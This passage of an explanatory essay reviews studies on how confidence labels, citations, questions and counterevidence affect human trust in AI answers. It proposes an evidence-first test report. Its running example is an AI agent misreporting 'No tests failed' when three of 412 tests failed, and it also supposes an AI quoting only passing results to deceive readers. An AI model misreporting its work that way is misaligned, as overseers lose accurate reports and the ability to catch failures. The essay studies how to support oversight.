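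A confidence label could help people decide which answers to check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer could be right or wrong regardless of its label. People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale), even though one of the low-confidence labels said 30%. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust in the chatbot.

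Interviews with eight people suggest that such labels can be ambiguous. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to verify it. In that case, the label would discourage the check that could expose a false denial.

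The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so, unlike Kim and colleagues' work on hedged wording, it can't show whether people would have followed the advice.

Even a well-understood label can't help if the AI is confident when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues' model had fairly accurate confidence scores, but its reported accuracy implies that it was more than 62% confident in about 125 of its 236 errors. Under their proposal, no person would have checked those answers. A model that never received an image might output "normal" on all 50 runs, and a confidence score based on agreement between runs would then be 100%.

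### Links that few people open

Many chatbots cite web pages, which lets users check the evidence, but few users do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked fewer than 25% of the references on every system. With ChatGPT, they hovered over about 22% and clicked about 12%. They still gave most of the systems satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5.

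Citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and the researchers had secretly replaced some of the citations with links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though less than when the links were relevant. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

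Ding and colleagues found that people checked citations in only 9.77% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation counted as checking it. Random citations led people to place undeserved trust in an answer only when they didn't check them. When they did check, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations.

People can trust an answer more without relying on it more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links reduced the share of people who agreed with it from 78.2% to 68.2%. When it gave a right answer, agreement was slightly higher with links. Yet links made people more confident in their final answers whether the AI was right or wrong.

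The links in this experiment all led to real, relevant pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked a link found the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and most of them still got the answer wrong in these cases.

These results suggest showing the relevant passage, as Jain and colleagues did, instead of only linking to it. The choice of passage also seems to matter. Raters who saw the model's search results without its selected quotations did about as well as unaided raters, although the search results included short extracts from web pages.

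### Questions and counterevidence

Two further proposals are meant to interrupt people who are about to accept an AI's answer. Jovchevski and colleagues describe "reflection machines", which ask people questions about a recommendation. For example, one might ask a doctor what else could explain a patient's symptoms or point out that the patient is unusual.

A reflection machine could be biased or miss the important question. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited because the machine gives people questions instead of facts they might accept without checking. But a question can direct attention to the wrong place, as the AI-written questions about gardening did in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

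The other proposal, from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, is to build "defeaters" into a system. An undercutting defeater gives people a reason to doubt the basis of the AI's answer, such as a warning that the data may be unreliable. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer, such as laboratory results that point to another disease.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters more suitable for countering automation bias. For a false denial, the choice depends on the cause. If an agent misread a log, a line from the log showing three failures would rebut its report. If the agent never opened the log, it has no such line to show, so an undercutting message such as "no log file was read" would be more useful. A separate program would have to produce these messages, because an agent that hasn't detected its mistake won't warn about it.

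Jovchevski and colleagues did not test either design. They acknowledge that people may not have time to reflect in an emergency, and that users might ignore frequent warnings or answer the questions mechanically. They suggest varying the questions so that people can't give the same answer every time.

### Objections to showing evidence

An AI can mislead people with evidence as well as with verdicts. It could accurately quote a line showing that every test in one group passed but leave out the group that failed. Someone who read only that line would be more confident in a false conclusion. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) warns that citations can create "an illusion of evidentiary grounding". Jain and colleagues' model was meant to find useful evidence, so their results can't show how people would respond to quotations chosen to deceive them.

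Ordinary software can prevent some of this. Jain and colleagues used a program to reject any output whose quotations did not match the search results word for word. For test results, a program could also count the tests and confirm that none are missing from the report. It is much harder to check automatically whether a few quotations fairly represent everything written about a historical event.

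Checking also takes time. In a follow-up experiment with search results and quotations, raters completed about 15 sentences an hour. Jain and colleagues combined several people's ratings of each low-confidence sentence and accepted the model's verdicts on the rest. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% for the model alone to 91.3%, or about 70 more correct judgments. At 15 sentences an hour, each extra correct judgment would have taken roughly an hour and a half of people's time, which could be worthwhile for a safety test but not for a trivia question.

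A third objection is that people may ignore good advice if they don't see a verdict or if a second AI disputes it. When Jain and colleagues' model was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only search results and quotations. If people responded the same way to a more accurate model, showing the verdict would work better once the model was right about three-quarters of the time. By a similar calculation from Rahman and colleagues' results, a single adviser would work better than a debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time.

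People might follow a more accurate AI more often, which would change both estimates. The estimates also weight all mistakes equally, although missing a failed safety test may be far worse than investigating a false alarm. But the objection is reasonable for an AI that is nearly always right about something people find hard to judge. It is much weaker when the evidence is a single plain line, because a person who reads "3 failed" doesn't need a verdict.

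### Rewriting "no tests failed"

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to run 412 tests, three of them fail, and the agent reports "No tests failed." The table shows an evidence-first message that could replace this report, along with the failure each part addresses.

| Part of the message | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| "Log created at 14:32 today, after the latest code change" | The agent read an old log or no log at all |
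| "3 failed, 409 passed" (copied from the log) | The agent misstated the result, or the programmer didn't open the log |
| "412 tests found, 412 run" | The agent skipped tests or reported only a favorable selection |
| The names of the three failed tests, with links to the relevant lines | The programmer overlooked the total or doubts it |
| "Not tested: payments on mobile phones" | The programmer assumes that the tests covered everything |
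| "Release or hold?" | The programmer approves the work without making a decision |

Ordinary software should copy the time, counts and test names from the log, because a language model could invent a plausible total as easily as it wrote "No tests failed." If the software can't find a log, it should display "No log found, result unknown" instead of treating the absence of reported failures as a pass. The programmer's team would need to maintain any list of untested features, since it can't come from the log.

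The message deliberately omits the agent's own verdict. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a few of the AI's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. In one case, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the figures in its explanation put the share at about half. People still agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. If the message put "No tests failed" above "3 failed, 409 passed", some readers would probably accept the first line and overlook the second.

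Showing the result in the message removes the need to open the log and should make the failure easier to notice, so overseers could catch more false reports. But a tired programmer may still not read it properly. No published experiment appears to have tested a message like this as a whole. An employer could test one by planting errors and comparing how many failed runs the staff approve with each version of the report.
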